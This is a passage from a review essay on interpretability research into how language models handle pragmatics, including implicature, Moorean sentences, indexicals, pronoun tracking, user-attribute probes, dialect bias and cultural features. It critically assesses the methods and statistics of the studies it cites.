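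No one appears to have published this experiment. Researchers have used RSA with language models, but they take its quantities from the models' outputs. In *On the Same Wavelength?* (2025), a model has to give a clue to a position on a scale. The researchers score each of 32 candidate clues by multiplying the model's probability of producing the clue by its probability of recovering the position from it, then use the scores to choose among the clues. They carry out this pragmatic step outside the network. *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (2026) examines activations, but probes them for rhetorical intent, which is the result of an interpretation rather than a step towards it.

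A model might infer what a speaker implies even if researchers fail to find RSA's quantities in it, because it could weigh alternatives in some other form. *Looking forward* (2025), a discussion of linguistic theory and methods, notes that RSA does not capture every pragmatic phenomenon elegantly.

### Checking the listener against the speaker

RSA also predicts that a model's interpretations should follow from its own expectations about speakers, and researchers can check this from outputs alone. Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, tested the prediction on 12 models with sentences such as "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is." The philosopher G. E. Moore pointed out that such a sentence can be true and still be absurd to assert, because people who assert something present themselves as believing it.

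The models mostly treated sentences like "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe it" as odd, accepting them less often than ordinary sentences but more often than outright contradictions, as people do. Acceptance also depended on whether the speaker was asserting the sentence or reading part of it aloud. With step-by-step reasoning switched on, acceptance was 53 percentage points higher when a character read "The side gate is closed" from a worksheet and added that she didn't believe it than when she asserted the whole sentence. The same change raised acceptance of an ordinary sentence by only 6 points.

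The researchers then asked each model, in separate prompts, what a speaker could say in a given state and which states could lead a speaker to say a given sentence. The models' answers were inconsistent. For example, when a person's evidence shows that it is raining but the person believes it isn't, the models acting as speakers would have this person say only that it is not raining, but as listeners they accepted the same person as a possible source of the Moorean sentence. Reasoning made such mismatches more frequent. In the Qwen models and Claude Haiku 5.5, more than 89% of the reasoning traces mentioned Moore, and Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models recall a rule about the sentence.

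This result is a reason not to treat correct answers as evidence that a model reasons about speakers. It may not extend to "some", since few ordinary implicatures have a famous name and a philosophical literature for a model to recall. Both sets of answers were also explicit judgements about language use, and as with the Spanish passage, such judgements may not reflect what guides a model's ordinary writing.

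### What models get right, and when they learn it

On simple tests, recent models come close to people. Kang (2026), in *Understanding Conversational Implicatures in Humans and LLMs*, gave 20 people and several models the same short dialogues, each with two possible interpretations. The people chose the intended one 92.1% of the time. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, both well behind current models, were about as accurate when prompted to choose. People and models both did well on implicatures of "some" and worse on implicatures of manner, where the speaker suggests something by using an oddly roundabout phrase.

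Kang also measured surprisal, which is higher when a model assigns a text lower probability. By this measure, models chose the intended interpretation less often. However, the surprisal scores came from GPT-Neo-1.3B and RoBERTa-large, which are much older than the prompted models, so the gap may be due more to the models than to the measure. The prompted models also received a definition of implicature with each question, which may have improved their results. *Pragmatic Theories Enhance Understanding of Implied Meanings in LLMs* (2025) reports improvements from adding a summary of Grice's theory to the prompt. In *Implicature in Interaction* (2025), larger models matched human interpretations more closely than smaller ones.

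Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *The Pragmatic Mind of Machines*, studied when this ability appears during training. They compared 22 models at up to three stages: after learning to predict text, after training on example answers (supervised fine-tuning), and after training on which of two answers people prefer. Their dataset, AltPrag, pairs replies that say nearly the same thing in different ways. In one example, a colleague who is asked whether he is going to the gym says yes and admits that he has been slacking, while another replies, "Do I ever do anything else on a Friday?" The model has to explain what each speaker intends and why he might prefer his own wording.

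GPT-4.1 graded the explanations out of ten against human-checked references. Models with seven or eight billion parameters trained only to predict text averaged about 6, and most models scored 8 or more after preference training. For OLMo-2-7B, the fine-tuned version beat the text-prediction version in 73.1% of direct comparisons, and the preference-trained version beat the fine-tuned one in 80.2%. Yu and colleagues describe gains at every stage, but the text-prediction version of their largest OLMo model beat the fine-tuned one in 56.7% of comparisons.

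Writing a good explanation is a metapragmatic skill, and later training teaches models to write the sort of answer that graders like. Some of the improvement could therefore come from better explaining, with no change in what the model infers. An older yes-or-no test of implicature avoids this problem. Without further training, GPT-3 scored 57.7% on this test, OLMo-2-7B scored 71.7% and OLMo-2-32B scored 75.5%, while guessing gives about 50%. The newer models may have seen the test, which draws on a 2020 dataset, but their scores make it likely that they learn a good deal about implicature from predicting text.

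The study compares models only at the end of each stage, so it does not show when during the first stage the ability appears, or whether it appears gradually. It also does not examine activations, so it does not show whether a model gets better at implicatures by reasoning about speakers or by learning more of the phrases that usually signal an implied meaning. Either would raise its score.

### Do models use the same components to reason about minds?

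To reach his conclusion about the poems, Ben has to consider what Ana knows and what she wants him to believe. In people, pragmatic interpretation uses some of the same brain regions as theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and other mental states to others. In *On Emergent Social World Models*, Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) asked whether the two also share components in language models.

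In initial behavioural tests of 48 models, accuracy on theory-of-mind tasks correlated with accuracy on pragmatic tasks at 0.68. Theory-of-mind scores predicted pragmatic scores better than two general language benchmarks did. This is weak evidence for shared components, because many of the theory-of-mind and pragmatic tasks involve understanding a short story, while the benchmarks test grammar and whether one sentence follows from another.

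The internal experiment used functional localization, a technique from neuroscience that finds the parts of a brain, or here a network, that respond differently to two matched sets of stories. The target stories require reasoning about a mind. In one, Tom leaves his keys in a bowl, Mia moves them to a drawer while he is out, and the model has to say where Tom will look first. The control stories require similar reasoning, but not about a mind. In one, a bus now leaves an hour later than the time printed on the schedule, and the model has to give the printed time.

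The researchers recorded every unit, meaning every single number in the activation leaving each layer, at the last token before the answer. For each unit they calculated

t = (mean_target − mean_control) / √(s²_target / n_target + s²_control / n_control)

where s² is the variance within a set and n is the number of stories in it. A large positive or negative t means that the unit reliably distinguishes the two sets. They kept the statistically significant units, up to the 1% with the most extreme values. In a model with 32 layers of 4,096 units, that is at most about 1,300. They then set these units to zero and repeated the tests. For comparison, they zeroed the same number of units that barely distinguished the two sets.

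They did this in 20 models with eight localizers, each a way of choosing units using one or more of four suites of stories. GPT-5 wrote the 1,400 stories, following examples from brain-imaging research. The averages over all models and localizers are below, where positive numbers mean a greater loss of accuracy.

| Comparison | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on theory-of-mind tasks | 0.25 | 0.14 to 0.35 |
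| Additional loss beyond zeroing the comparison units | 0.06 | 0.02 to 0.11 |
| Loss on pragmatic tasks | 0.30 | 0.20 to 0.39 |
| Additional loss beyond zeroing the comparison units | 0.07 | 0.02 to 0.12 |
| Loss on general language benchmarks | 0.13 | −0.10 to 0.35 |
| Pragmatic loss minus general language loss | 0.17 | −0.07 to 0.41 |

If the estimates are in log-odds, the usual scale for this kind of regression, a loss of 0.30 would take a model from 70% accuracy to about 63%. Zeroing the comparison units instead would take it to about 65%. Roughly three quarters of the damage to pragmatic interpretation therefore does not depend on whether the units distinguish stories about minds. The remaining effect is probably real but small. The last row is also inconclusive because its interval includes zero. The experiment therefore does not establish that the units matter more for pragmatics than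 for language in general.

The effects differed greatly between localizers, which the averages don't show. The localizer based on economic games had by far the clearest effect on pragmatic tasks (0.58, which was 0.50 more than the comparison units), but it also lowered scores on the general language benchmarks. The suite closest to pragmatics, which contrasts deceptive and ironic remarks with literal and meaningless ones, did not have the predicted effect, which Tsvilodub and colleagues find puzzling. One possible reason is that the model had to label each remark as "literal", "deceitful", "ironic" or "meaningless", so the correct answers for the target and control stories were always different words. Unit activity recorded just before the answer might therefore reflect only which word the model was about to produce. The units this suite picked out were concentrated in the last layers, which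 fits this explanation.

The researchers also tested 13 models on entity tracking, which here meant remembering which box contained which object. For most localizers, zeroing the selected units impaired entity tracking more than it impaired theory of mind or pragmatics. Following Tom's story requires remembering where the keys are and what Tom has seen, so the shared components may partly serve to track this kind of information.

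Tsvilodub and colleagues call their evidence "suggestive" and describe ablation as a coarse tool. They add that their results depend on whether the datasets, all of which are in English, measure the right abilities. The study roughly locates units that models use for both theory-of-mind and pragmatic tasks. It does not show what those units compute, so it does not establish whether a model represents what else Ana might have said.

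### Layers that help and layers that harm

Vashistha, Bibhuti and colleagues tested entity tracking in conversation more directly with *PRAGWORLD*, a benchmark presented at the AAAI conference in 2026. They made small changes to dialogues and asked yes-or-no questions about them. In one dialogue, A asks whether B left oranges in the garage, and B replies that he left the watermelons there, which implies that he left no oranges. Changing "watermelons" to "oranges" reverses the answer. One of the seven kinds of change replaces "all" with "some", so the right answer depends on the same implicature as in Ana's case.

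On the hand-made part of the benchmark, Phi-3.5-mini answered 78.6% of the original questions and 74.1% of the altered ones correctly. It got an original and all of its altered versions right only 49.0% of the time, which tied for the best result. The percentages fit 98 originals with about four altered versions each. A model making independent errors at these rates would get a whole group right only about 24% of the time, so Phi's mistakes cluster in particular conversations. Vashistha and colleagues take scores like Phi's as evidence of a fragile grasp of the conversation, but Phi is more consistent than the drop to 49% suggests.

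The researchers patched activations from an altered conversation into the original, at the words the two shared. In a further-trained version of Phi, patches up to layer 16 made little difference, but at layer 17 the model shifted suddenly towards the answer that fit the altered conversation, presumably because information about the changed word had by then spread to the rest of the conversation. In Llama-3.1-8B, the shift came as early as layer 5 and faded around layer 16. These patterns come from individual conversations, so they may not be typical.

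The researchers also set the output of each feed-forward network to zero, one layer at a time. They called a layer useful if this lowered accuracy and harmful if it raised accuracy. In the original Phi, layers 2, 9 and 16 were useful, while layers 5, 6, 7, 11, 13, 17 and 31 were harmful. The researchers suggest that the harmful layers rely on misleading cues, and they designed a training method that penalises those layers' outputs.

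The labels are less informative than they sound, since a layer counts as harmful if zeroing it raises accuracy by any amount. Phi also answered "no" too often, scoring 86.1% when "no" was correct and 66.1% when "yes" was. Zeroing a layer could therefore raise accuracy just by making "yes" more likely, without improving the model's understanding of the dialogue.

The harmful layers had their largest effect on questions where "and" was changed to "or", which is the most relevant clue. Someone who says that Jack put apples or oranges in the backyard usually implies that he did not put both there, much as "some" implies "not all". The ablation shows that certain layers interfere with answering these questions, but it does not show whether the model fails to draw the implicature, understand "or", or remember the fruit.

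### What an explanation would add

A component can be necessary for an inference without performing it. If an attention head copies the word "some" to the end of the prompt, disabling the head would remove the implicature even if it never compares "some" with "all". *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) repeats a warning that patching shows a causal contribution under a particular setup but does not fully explain a model's algorithm. *Weight Patching* (2026) similarly notes that a module can matter because of the information its activations carry, even though its own parameters do not implement the ability.

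In *Tug-of-war between idioms' figurative and literal interpretations in LLMs*, Oh, Huang and colleagues (2025) intervened on Llama-3.2-1B's activations to test how it interprets idioms. They gave the model sentences such as "He would kick the bucket because he was so" and compared the total probability of continuations that fit dying, such as "old", with that of continuations that fit kicking a container, such as "angry". Replacing the attention output at the idiom in layer 1 with an average lowered the figurative total by 0.30 and raised the literal total by 0.16. Patching the idiom's early activations into "kick the container" made the figurative continuations more likely on average, while patching random components had almost no effect.

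The researchers also traced both interpretations through the network. Early layers retrieve the figurative meaning, which the activation at "because" then begins to favour. A more direct route to the prediction favours the literal meaning. If an earlier sentence supports the literal reading, early layers suppress the figurative one. This account is incomplete, but it separates retrieving a meaning from choosing between meanings, and it predicts how interfering with a given step should affect each reading. Neither Tsvilodub and colleagues nor Vashistha and colleagues offer such an account for implicature.

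Idioms are easier to explain than implied meanings, because a model can learn "kick the bucket" as a fixed phrase with a fixed meaning. But when someone is asked whether there is any milk and replies, "I'm going to the supermarket in five minutes," the model has to infer from the context that the milk has run out. To explain that inference, researchers would have to find where the model connects the reply to the question, and what in its activations leads it to conclude that the milk has run out rather than that there is some left.

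## Do a model's activations show who is speaking and what their language signals?

"I'm going to the supermarket in five minutes" is a useful reply to a question about milk only if the hearer knows who "I" is. This takes no effort face to face, but it is harder when people report each other's words. If Ana says "Peter says that I am smart", "I" refers to Ana, but if she says 'Peter says, "I am smart"', it refers to Peter.

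Social indexes work similarly. A slang word or regional form usually points to the person who uses it, but if Ana is quoting Peter, it points to Peter. To handle either kind of index, a model has to track whose words it is reading.

### "I", "you", "here" and "tomorrow"

In *Un-considering Contextual Information*, Oğuz, Bakman and Yaldiz (2025) tested four models from 2024 on sentences like Ana's. They used GPT-4o to write 1,600 multiple-choice questions, 400 for each of four English indexicals, and checked a quarter of them by hand. Each sentence appeared with and without quotation marks, after a story that made either the right or the wrong reading more tempting. For example, "I" refers to Ana when there are no quotation marks, but a reader who has just learned that Peter is arrogant may expect him to call himself smart.

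The models did best on "I". Without quotation marks, they averaged 99% accuracy. With quotation marks, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro stayed above 94% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 89%, but DeepSeek-V3 fell to 17% when the story favoured the wrong reading. For "you", the story affected every model's answers. For "tomorrow", 83 to 100% of the models' answers counted from the day on which the speech was reported, so they were mostly right without quotation marks and mostly wrong with them.

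The results for "here" are harder to interpret. In sentences without quotation marks, the paper gives accuracies above 96% when the story favoured the wrong reading and below 2% when it favoured the right one. This looks like a mistake under the paper's scoring rule, and the figures are probably the share of answers that chose the place in the reported conversation. If so, the models followed the story almost completely. The rule may also be too strict for "here", which storytellers sometimes use for a place in the story.

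If a model had one representation of the reported situation, including its speaker, place and time, quotation marks should help it about equally with all four words. The uneven scores suggest that these models had learned to handle each word separately. But the experiment measured only the models' behaviour, as the researchers acknowledge, and current models may do much better.

Turkish allows an exception to the rule that "I" refers to the speaker. *Burak Almanca biliyorum sanıyor*, "Burak thinks I know German", can mean that Burak thinks he himself knows German, even without quotation marks. If the verb *biliyorum* changes to *bildiğimi*, "I" can only refer to the speaker. *Do LLMs Recognize me, When I is not me* (Oğuz, Ciftci and Bakman, 2024) has 156 questions on this contrast, again with stories that favour one reading or the other. The accuracies of two models are below, with the scores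 that two simple strategies would get.

| | Grammar allows both readings | Grammar allows only the speaker |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88% | 55% |
| Cohere's Aya | 75% | 76% |
| Always following the story | 100% | 50% |
| Always choosing the speaker | 50% | 100% |

GPT-4's scores are close to those of the first strategy. It seems to have based its answers on whom the story was about and largely ignored the verb ending that should have determined them. The researchers' statistical analysis supports this, since the story was the only factor that significantly affected GPT-4's choices.

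### How models keep a person's pronoun

More is known about the mechanism for third-person pronouns. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (Trinley, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) uses short passages about two people. In one, the first sentence uses "they" for a technician, the second uses "she" for a customer, and the third returns to the technician but leaves the pronoun blank. People almost always fill the blank with "they". A model could also write "they" by tracking which pronoun goes with the technician. It could instead repeat the latest pronoun and write "she", or follow a stereotype about technicians and write "he".

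To find out which of these a model does, the researchers used distributed alignment search, a form of activation patching that is more flexible because it doesn't require choosing a direction in advance. They trained a program to find the part of the activation that, when copied from one passage into another, changes the pronoun as a given hypothesis predicts. They found such a part for all three hypotheses in each of the six models they searched this way. At the best layer, copying this part produced the predicted pronoun 90 to 100% of the time in Gemma-2-9B and 60 to 94% in the others.

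Because the program learns to produce the predicted change, it could find a part of the activation that the model rarely relies on. The researchers therefore tested the part found for each hypothesis on examples designed for the others. Repeating the latest pronoun was clearly separate, but remembering the technician's pronoun and following the stereotype overlapped.

Their main result is that a combination of the three mechanisms "accounts for 91–99.5%" of the models' behaviour. This figure measures the similarity between the predicted and actual probabilities of "he", "she" and "they", not a share of the answers, and the measure is not very demanding. Leaving out the memory for the technician's pronoun made little difference, and in OLMo-2-13B it raised the similarity from 0.953 to 0.975. With that mechanism alone, the similarity was still between 0.70 and 0.98.

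The evidence from individual attention heads is stronger. Disabling 11 heads that link an occupation to its pronoun lowered OLMo-2-1B's accuracy from 94% to 16%, while disabling 11 random heads lowered it by 7 points. In Llama-3.1-8B, disabling the corresponding heads lowered accuracy no more than disabling random ones. In Qwen2.5-7B, disabling a single head that copies recent pronouns raised accuracy from 46% to 90%, which suggests that copying had been causing errors. Each of these tests used only 50 passages. The first set of heads also seems to be involved in both memory and stereotype, so the drop in OLMo's accuracy does not show which of the two the model was using.

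"They" in these passages refers to someone the text has already mentioned, whereas "I" refers to whoever is speaking. A researcher could study "I" with two sentences, 'Ana said, "I am late"' and "Ana said that I am late". In each, she would patch the activation at "Ana" with the activation at "Ben" from the same sentence about Ben, then ask the model who is late. If the model represents who is saying "I", the answer should change from Ana to Ben in the first sentence and stay the same in the second.

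### Reading the user from a conversation

The stereotype about technicians is a social association, since a job's name makes one gender's pronoun more likely. Researchers have looked for similar associations with the person talking to the model. The best-known attempt is by Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*. They had GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat write 13,900 conversations in which an imaginary user had a given age, gender, education or socioeconomic status. They added the words "I think the age of this user is", or the equivalent for the other attributes, and trained probes on Llama-2-Chat-13B's activations after those words.

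The probes were 94 to 98% accurate, which Chen and colleagues took as evidence that the model has an internal "user model". *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) tested a simpler explanation by training a classifier on counts of words and letter sequences in the same conversations, without using a language model.

| Attribute | Probe on activations | Wording alone | Wording alone, trained on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested on Llama's |
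|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 98% | 98% | 88% |
| Gender | 94% | 92% | 76% |
| Education | 96% | 97% | – |
| Socioeconomic status | 97% | 96% | 90% |

Every probe's accuracy falls within the margin of error of the wording classifier's. The classifier also partly learned how a particular model writes such characters, since it did worse on conversations from the other model. Chen and colleagues had argued that their probes were not just picking up the raw text, because accuracy generally rose in later layers, but this could also happen if the model simply gathers more of the obvious cues at the last position. Garg says that the comparison does not rule out a user model. The imaginary users had instructions to make the attribute evident, so no probe could have done much better than the wording classifier on these conversations.

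Chen and colleagues' causal test does not face this objection. They trained a second set of probes on activations at the end of the user's message, with no added question. They then steered the model along the resulting directions while it answered 30 questions per attribute. GPT-4 judged which answer was which in pairs steered in opposite directions, such as towards high and low status. It was right on 28 to 30 questions for each attribute, compared with the 15 expected from guessing. When steered towards low status, the model told a user asking about travel to Hawaii that there were no direct flights, though it had suggested some before.

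The second set of probes was slightly less accurate than the first but steered the model better. This fits the difference between naming a property and acting on it, which also appeared when Claude continued a Spanish passage. Activations read after "I think the age of this user is" may mostly reflect how the model would complete that sentence. *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) improved the probes by adding a category for users the text gives no information about, but kept a similar prompt. It also found that models sometimes didn't mention a user's age even though their answers showed they had retained it.

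Chen and colleagues displayed the probes' estimates live to 19 people as they chatted with the model. After six turns, the estimates of age, gender and education were right 78% of the time on average. However, all 19 had degrees and at least 17 were adults under 35, and guessing "adult", "college" and "female" for everyone would have been right at least 82% of the time. Some of the errors were more informative. One man saw that the probe had classified him as a woman while the model was suggesting dresses, so the wrong estimate apparently matched how the model was treating him.

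### Real users are harder to read

In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) repeated the search with conversations by real people who had reported their own attributes. They trained probes on Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.1 8B and scored them with macro F1, which gives small groups as much weight as large ones. The best scores were around 40 out of 100 with all groups included and around 70 when the probe chose between two equally common groups, where guessing gives about 50. Kimi K2.6, a much larger model, outperformed a baseline that always names the most common group on only two of seven attributes, gender and English proficiency.

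The researchers also added questions to the end of these conversations, such as what salary the user should ask for. Where groups differed significantly, the largest gap between their average recommended salaries was about $340, while recommendations in individual conversations differed by as much as $20,000. The topic of the conversation, such as a job search or travel, predicted the model's advice much better than the user's group did.

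These results greatly weaken the idea that models routinely infer who a user is and tailor their advice, but they don't show that models ignore social cues. Many participants started from an assigned prompt, which left them less room to reveal anything, and a single strong cue may matter more than a whole conversation about cafes. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) examined such cues, including a mention of Kwanzaa and the slang phrase "no cap". Larger internal changes at selected layers came with larger shifts in the model's recommendations, and steering against the average direction of those changes suppressed the shifts. This is causal evidence that the cues matter, but it combines what people talk about, such as Kwanzaa, with how they talk, such as saying "no cap", and only the latter is a social index in the linguistic sense.

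A model's internal estimate of a user can change without changing its answer. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026), users stated their race, gender or socioeconomic status before asking a professional question. The models' internal estimate of the user's expertise varied with race and gender, but their output mostly did not. Socioeconomic status affected both. The paper concludes that behavioural tests underestimate bias. That may be right, but the models may also make little use of this estimate when they answer. The pattern also differed between models. Gemma-2-2B gave higher estimates for White and Black users than for Hispanic and Asian users, while Gemma-2-9B gave high estimates for Hispanic, Black and low-income users.

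### What a dialect changes

Dialect gives a cleaner test than topic, because researchers can keep the content of a message nearly constant and change only its form. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* cites a 2024 finding by Valentin Hofmann and colleagues that dialect features alone led models to propose less prestigious jobs and, in hypothetical criminal cases, harsher sentences. A verb form has no bearing on guilt or competence, so to link them a model needs associations about the kind of person who talks that way. Silverstein's higher orders of indexicality describe such associations.

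Later studies have mostly used African American English. *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* (2025) found that Llama 3.1 8B adjusted the style of its explanations for users who wrote in this dialect. A version with its safeguards removed adjusted more, and its explanations scored 11% higher on readability with almost no change in accuracy. Readers might find the simpler explanations considerate or condescending, and a readability score does not measure that difference.

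*The Dialect Tax* (2026) compared hidden states for standard and dialect versions of the same text in nine models. Similarity was low in the first layers, rose quickly in the middle layers and fell again near the output. Adding generic noise to the text produced much the same curve. Yet dialect lowered accuracy on reasoning tasks by 3.09 percentage points, compared with 0.04 to 1.23 points for noise and translation. The paper infers that dialects "look similar to noise" to a model, but the curves only measure how far the hidden states for each altered text are from those for the original. Two hidden states can be equally far from a third and still be far from each other, so a model may well represent dialect and noise differently, as the difference in accuracy suggests.

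*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested six models with 14 to 70 billion parameters and found that they favored continuations in standard English even after a passage in African American English. Negative concord, as in "ain't nobody", triggered this most strongly. The researchers used causal tracing, a form of patching, to choose layers and then steered along a dialect direction. Steering produced about twice the improvement of the best alternative, and the models' standard English stayed largely fluent. Such a direction clearly affects which forms a model writes, but it could do so even if the model doesn't associate those forms with any idea of what their speakers are like.

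### Mocking, quoting and accommodating

The social meaning of a linguistic form depends on more than the group it is associated with. Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman (2025), in *Culture is Not Trivia*, discuss an example from Elaine Chun's research at an American high school, where Asian American students sometimes talked in the style of a "foreign speaker". A student might do this to accommodate her immigrant parents, or to mock someone in front of a classmate. When she is quoting someone, a single utterance can do both, depending on how listeners interpret it.

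A probe that had learned to link the style with recent immigrants would probably respond in much the same way each time. People do associate the style with that group, but the probe would wrongly classify the student as a member of it. More training data of the usual kind would not solve the problem. The labels used by Chen and colleagues and by Neplenbroek and colleagues record which group a person belongs to, not what the person is using a form to do, so a probe could score perfectly on either dataset and still fail to distinguish mockery from accommodation.

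Mockery also depends on a higher order of indexicality than group membership. It works because the classmates share ideas about what people with that accent are like. Hofmann and colleagues' results suggest that models have learned many such associations, at least about African American English. A model also needs a way to separate the speaker from the person whose voice she is borrowing. The quoted "I" requires the same separation, and GPT-3 failed to make it for a social index when it kept the honorific for Kimura inside Takahashi's quoted words. The same problem can arise when a user asks what her son means by "no cap". If the model starts recommending things for teenagers, it has mistaken her son's phrase for her own language.

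Researchers could test for this separation by putting the same accented sentence into two scenes. In one, Mei is talking to her mother about her friend Kevin, and in the other she is talking to her friend Kevin about her mother. The two descriptions contain the same words, so a classifier that only counts words could not tell them apart, which addresses much of Garg's objection. Probes applied at the end of the sentence should detect the same borrowed voice in both scenes but a different attitude towards it. If patching the attitude from one scene into the other changed whether the model described Mei as teasing, the model would be using more than the link between a form and a group. The scene has to come before the sentence, because later text such as "just kidding" could not affect those activations. A text-only model would also have to recognise the accent from spelling, word choice and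 grammar.

The distinction between accommodation and mockery also matters for a model's own replies. Zhou and colleagues cite research showing that speakers of German dialects may want technology to understand their dialect but not to reply in it. Steering a model towards African American English may make its text match the user's more closely, but some users could feel mocked.

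## Do cultural features in models encode cultural meaning or facts about cultures?

Anthropologists would count the shared ideas that let classmates recognise a mocked accent as part of culture. Researchers who look for culture inside language models have mostly studied associations that are easier to label, such as which foods, games, gods and survey answers go with which country or language. Models clearly represent many of these associations, but it is less clear that they therefore represent what these things mean to the people concerned.

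### Neurons for six cultures

In *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models*, Namazifard and Galke (2025) looked for neurons that respond to a culture but not to its language. They gathered 85.2 million tokens of text for six cultures, each paired with one language: English, German, Danish, Chinese, Russian or Persian. The texts include proverbs, poems, slang, polite conversation and survey answers rewritten as statements, such as *Familie ist wichtig in meinem Leben* ("family is important in my life").

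For each neuron, they measured how often it was active on each culture's texts and rescaled the six rates to add up to 1. They then calculated the entropy of the result:

entropy = −Σ q_m log q_m

where q_m is the share for culture m. Entropy is low when a neuron is active mainly for one culture. A neuron that is active on 60% of the tokens for Persian and 2% for each of the others has an entropy of 0.64, while one that is equally active for all six has the maximum, 1.79. The researchers kept the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy. They found language neurons in the same way, using Wikipedia articles, and removed these from the culture neurons. On average, 56.7% of the culture neurons remained, and the researchers called them "pure" culture neurons.

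In four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, setting a culture's neurons to zero raised perplexity on that culture's texts and changed it little on other cultures' texts. Perplexity rises when a model predicts a text less well. In Llama-3.1-8B, zeroing the pure culture neurons had about 76% of the effect of zeroing all the culture neurons. Zeroing random neurons had almost no effect.

The models therefore use these neurons, and much more for one collection of texts than for the other five. But the collections for culture and language also differ in genre. A neuron that responds to casual German would be active on slang and conversation but not on German Wikipedia, so it would be wrongly counted as a pure culture neuron. Such neurons are quite likely to exist. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, which applies the same entropy measure to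 features, describes two English-specific features in the last layer of a small Llama model. One responds to filler words, idioms and bits of conversation, and the other to the numbers, dates and conjunctions of formal writing. A fairer test would hold the language constant, for instance by comparing German texts from Germany and Austria.

Namazifard and Galke also report that no pure culture neuron is common to all six cultures, and conclude that cultural representations are highly specific. Their method guarantees this result because it discards high-entropy neurons, and a neuron that is equally active for all six cultures has the highest possible entropy. They would have discarded a neuron that responded to obligations towards parents in every collection, for example.

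### Following a question through the layers

In *Entangled in Representations*, Yu, Jeong and colleagues (2025) asked what a model draws on when it answers a question about life in a particular country. The first version of their paper introduced CultureScope, a method that patches the activations behind a model's answer into a new prompt, which makes the model list related cultural knowledge. They then measured how much of one country's distinctive knowledge also appeared for another. Suppose the list for Iran contains saffron (with a weight of 0.5), tea (0.3) and Nowruz, the Persian new year (0.2). If only tea also appears for the United States, Iran's score towards the United States is 0.3.

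Western and well-documented countries had high scores, and the researchers concluded that models entangle the representations of different cultures. Less-documented cultures were less affected, probably because the models contained too little information about them. One weakness of the score is that it counts an item as shared if it appears even once for the other country, so a country for which the model lists many items will tend to overlap with all the rest.

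A later version of the paper replaces CultureScope with CulTrace, which follows a question through the model's layers. For each layer of three models with four to eight billion parameters, the researchers trained a language model as a decoder to describe that layer's activations in words. They took the activations from an instruction after the question ("Think about the answer...") so that the decoder could not simply read the question and answer it. Another language model labelled the descriptions.

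The descriptions first mentioned the topic, such as food or sport, then the country, then a specific answer, and finally the reasons for it. They often mentioned the country's region, such as North Africa for Algeria, or a different country before the right one. Llama-8B's results on BLEnD, one of the two sets of questions, differed widely between countries.

| Country in the question | Average layer where the right country first appears | Average accuracy across layers at naming the country |
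|---|---|---|
| China | 12.8 | 51% |
| United States | 13.2 | 38% |
| Spain | 13.9 | 53% |
| Iran | 16.5 | 40% |
| Azerbaijan | 18.4 | 22% |
| Algeria | 21.9 | 7% |

The model has 32 layers, so 7% accuracy is equivalent to naming Algeria correctly at about two layers, compared with 17 for Spain. Algeria also came last in the other two models. The low figure for the United States is an exception among well-documented countries. Yu and colleagues link it to earlier findings that models default to the United States when a question doesn't mention a country.

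The questions name the country, so the model does not have to infer it. CulTrace measures when information about the country reaches the later instruction in a form that the decoder can describe. The decoders also have their own biases. For Ministral-8B, the most common wrong culture was Inuit for nine of the ten countries, including Spain and the United States. This is probably because the decoder guesses when it can read little from the activation, not because Ministral draws on Inuit culture to answer questions about Spain. Japan, which Yu and colleagues call Llama's default culture, could also be a decoder's guess.

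The order of the countries is more trustworthy because it was similar in all three models. Poor decoders in the early layers are also unlikely to explain the order, since the decoders' accuracy on a separate test of factual questions varied by less than three percentage points from layer to layer. But CulTrace reads activations without changing them, so it cannot show whether a model gives worse answers about Algeria because the country appears late.

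### Olives, tea and sanctions

In *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation*, Khanuja, Liu and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders to build what they call cultural embeddings. They started with 4,334 statements about 22 countries, roughly half from CANDLE, a collection of statements about cultures, and the rest written by GPT-4.1. They ran the statements through three models and kept the features whose activity gave the most information about the country. A country's embedding is the average activity of these features over its statements.

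Many of the features have recognisable themes. Greece, Italy, Spain and Turkey share one that responds to olives and olive oil. Another responds to tea and is active for 18 of the 22 countries. Features specific to one country cover themes such as Indian cuisine and institutions, Japanese governance, and sanctions against Russia. A probe on Gemma-2-9B's activations identified the country with an F1 score of 53.2%, compared with 4.5% for guessing. The researchers had removed the countries' names from the statements, but a classifier that only counted words could also learn to associate olives with Greece. Some errors were unavoidable because the list treats England, Scotland and the United Kingdom as three separate countries.

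To steer a model towards a country, the researchers used the difference between that country's embedding and the average for the other countries. Two language models then judged pairs of creative texts, one produced by steering alone and the other by a prompt such as "I am from Thailand". With Gemma-2-9B, steering won 48% of the comparisons for faithfulness to the culture and lost 24%. For rarity, meaning the use of less common cultural material, it won 53% and lost 17%. Combining steering with the prompt did slightly better against the prompt alone than steering by itself did.

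The results varied by country. Steering towards Thailand won 19 of 25 comparisons for faithfulness, while steering towards Egypt won 5 and lost 11. When the prompt also named Egypt, steering won 13 and lost 5. Khanuja and colleagues suggest that the steering direction carries relevant knowledge about Egypt but does not identify the country well enough on its own.

The faithfulness results may overstate how well steering works. The researchers chose the steering strength separately for each country, using the smallest at which steered texts scored higher than prompted texts for cultural content. If they used the same texts for the comparisons, they had already picked strengths at which steering won. The rarity result is less open to this bias because they did not choose strengths by rarity, and it supports their view that models have cultural knowledge they don't use by default.

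When prompts gave no hint of a country, 33.1% of Gemma's texts were closest to the embedding for the United States and 26.9% to that for the United Kingdom. Steering towards each country in turn reduced an index of this concentration from 0.333 to 0.051. But the index uses the same features that the steering amplifies, so much of the reduction results from how the index is calculated.

### Recognising a god and naming one

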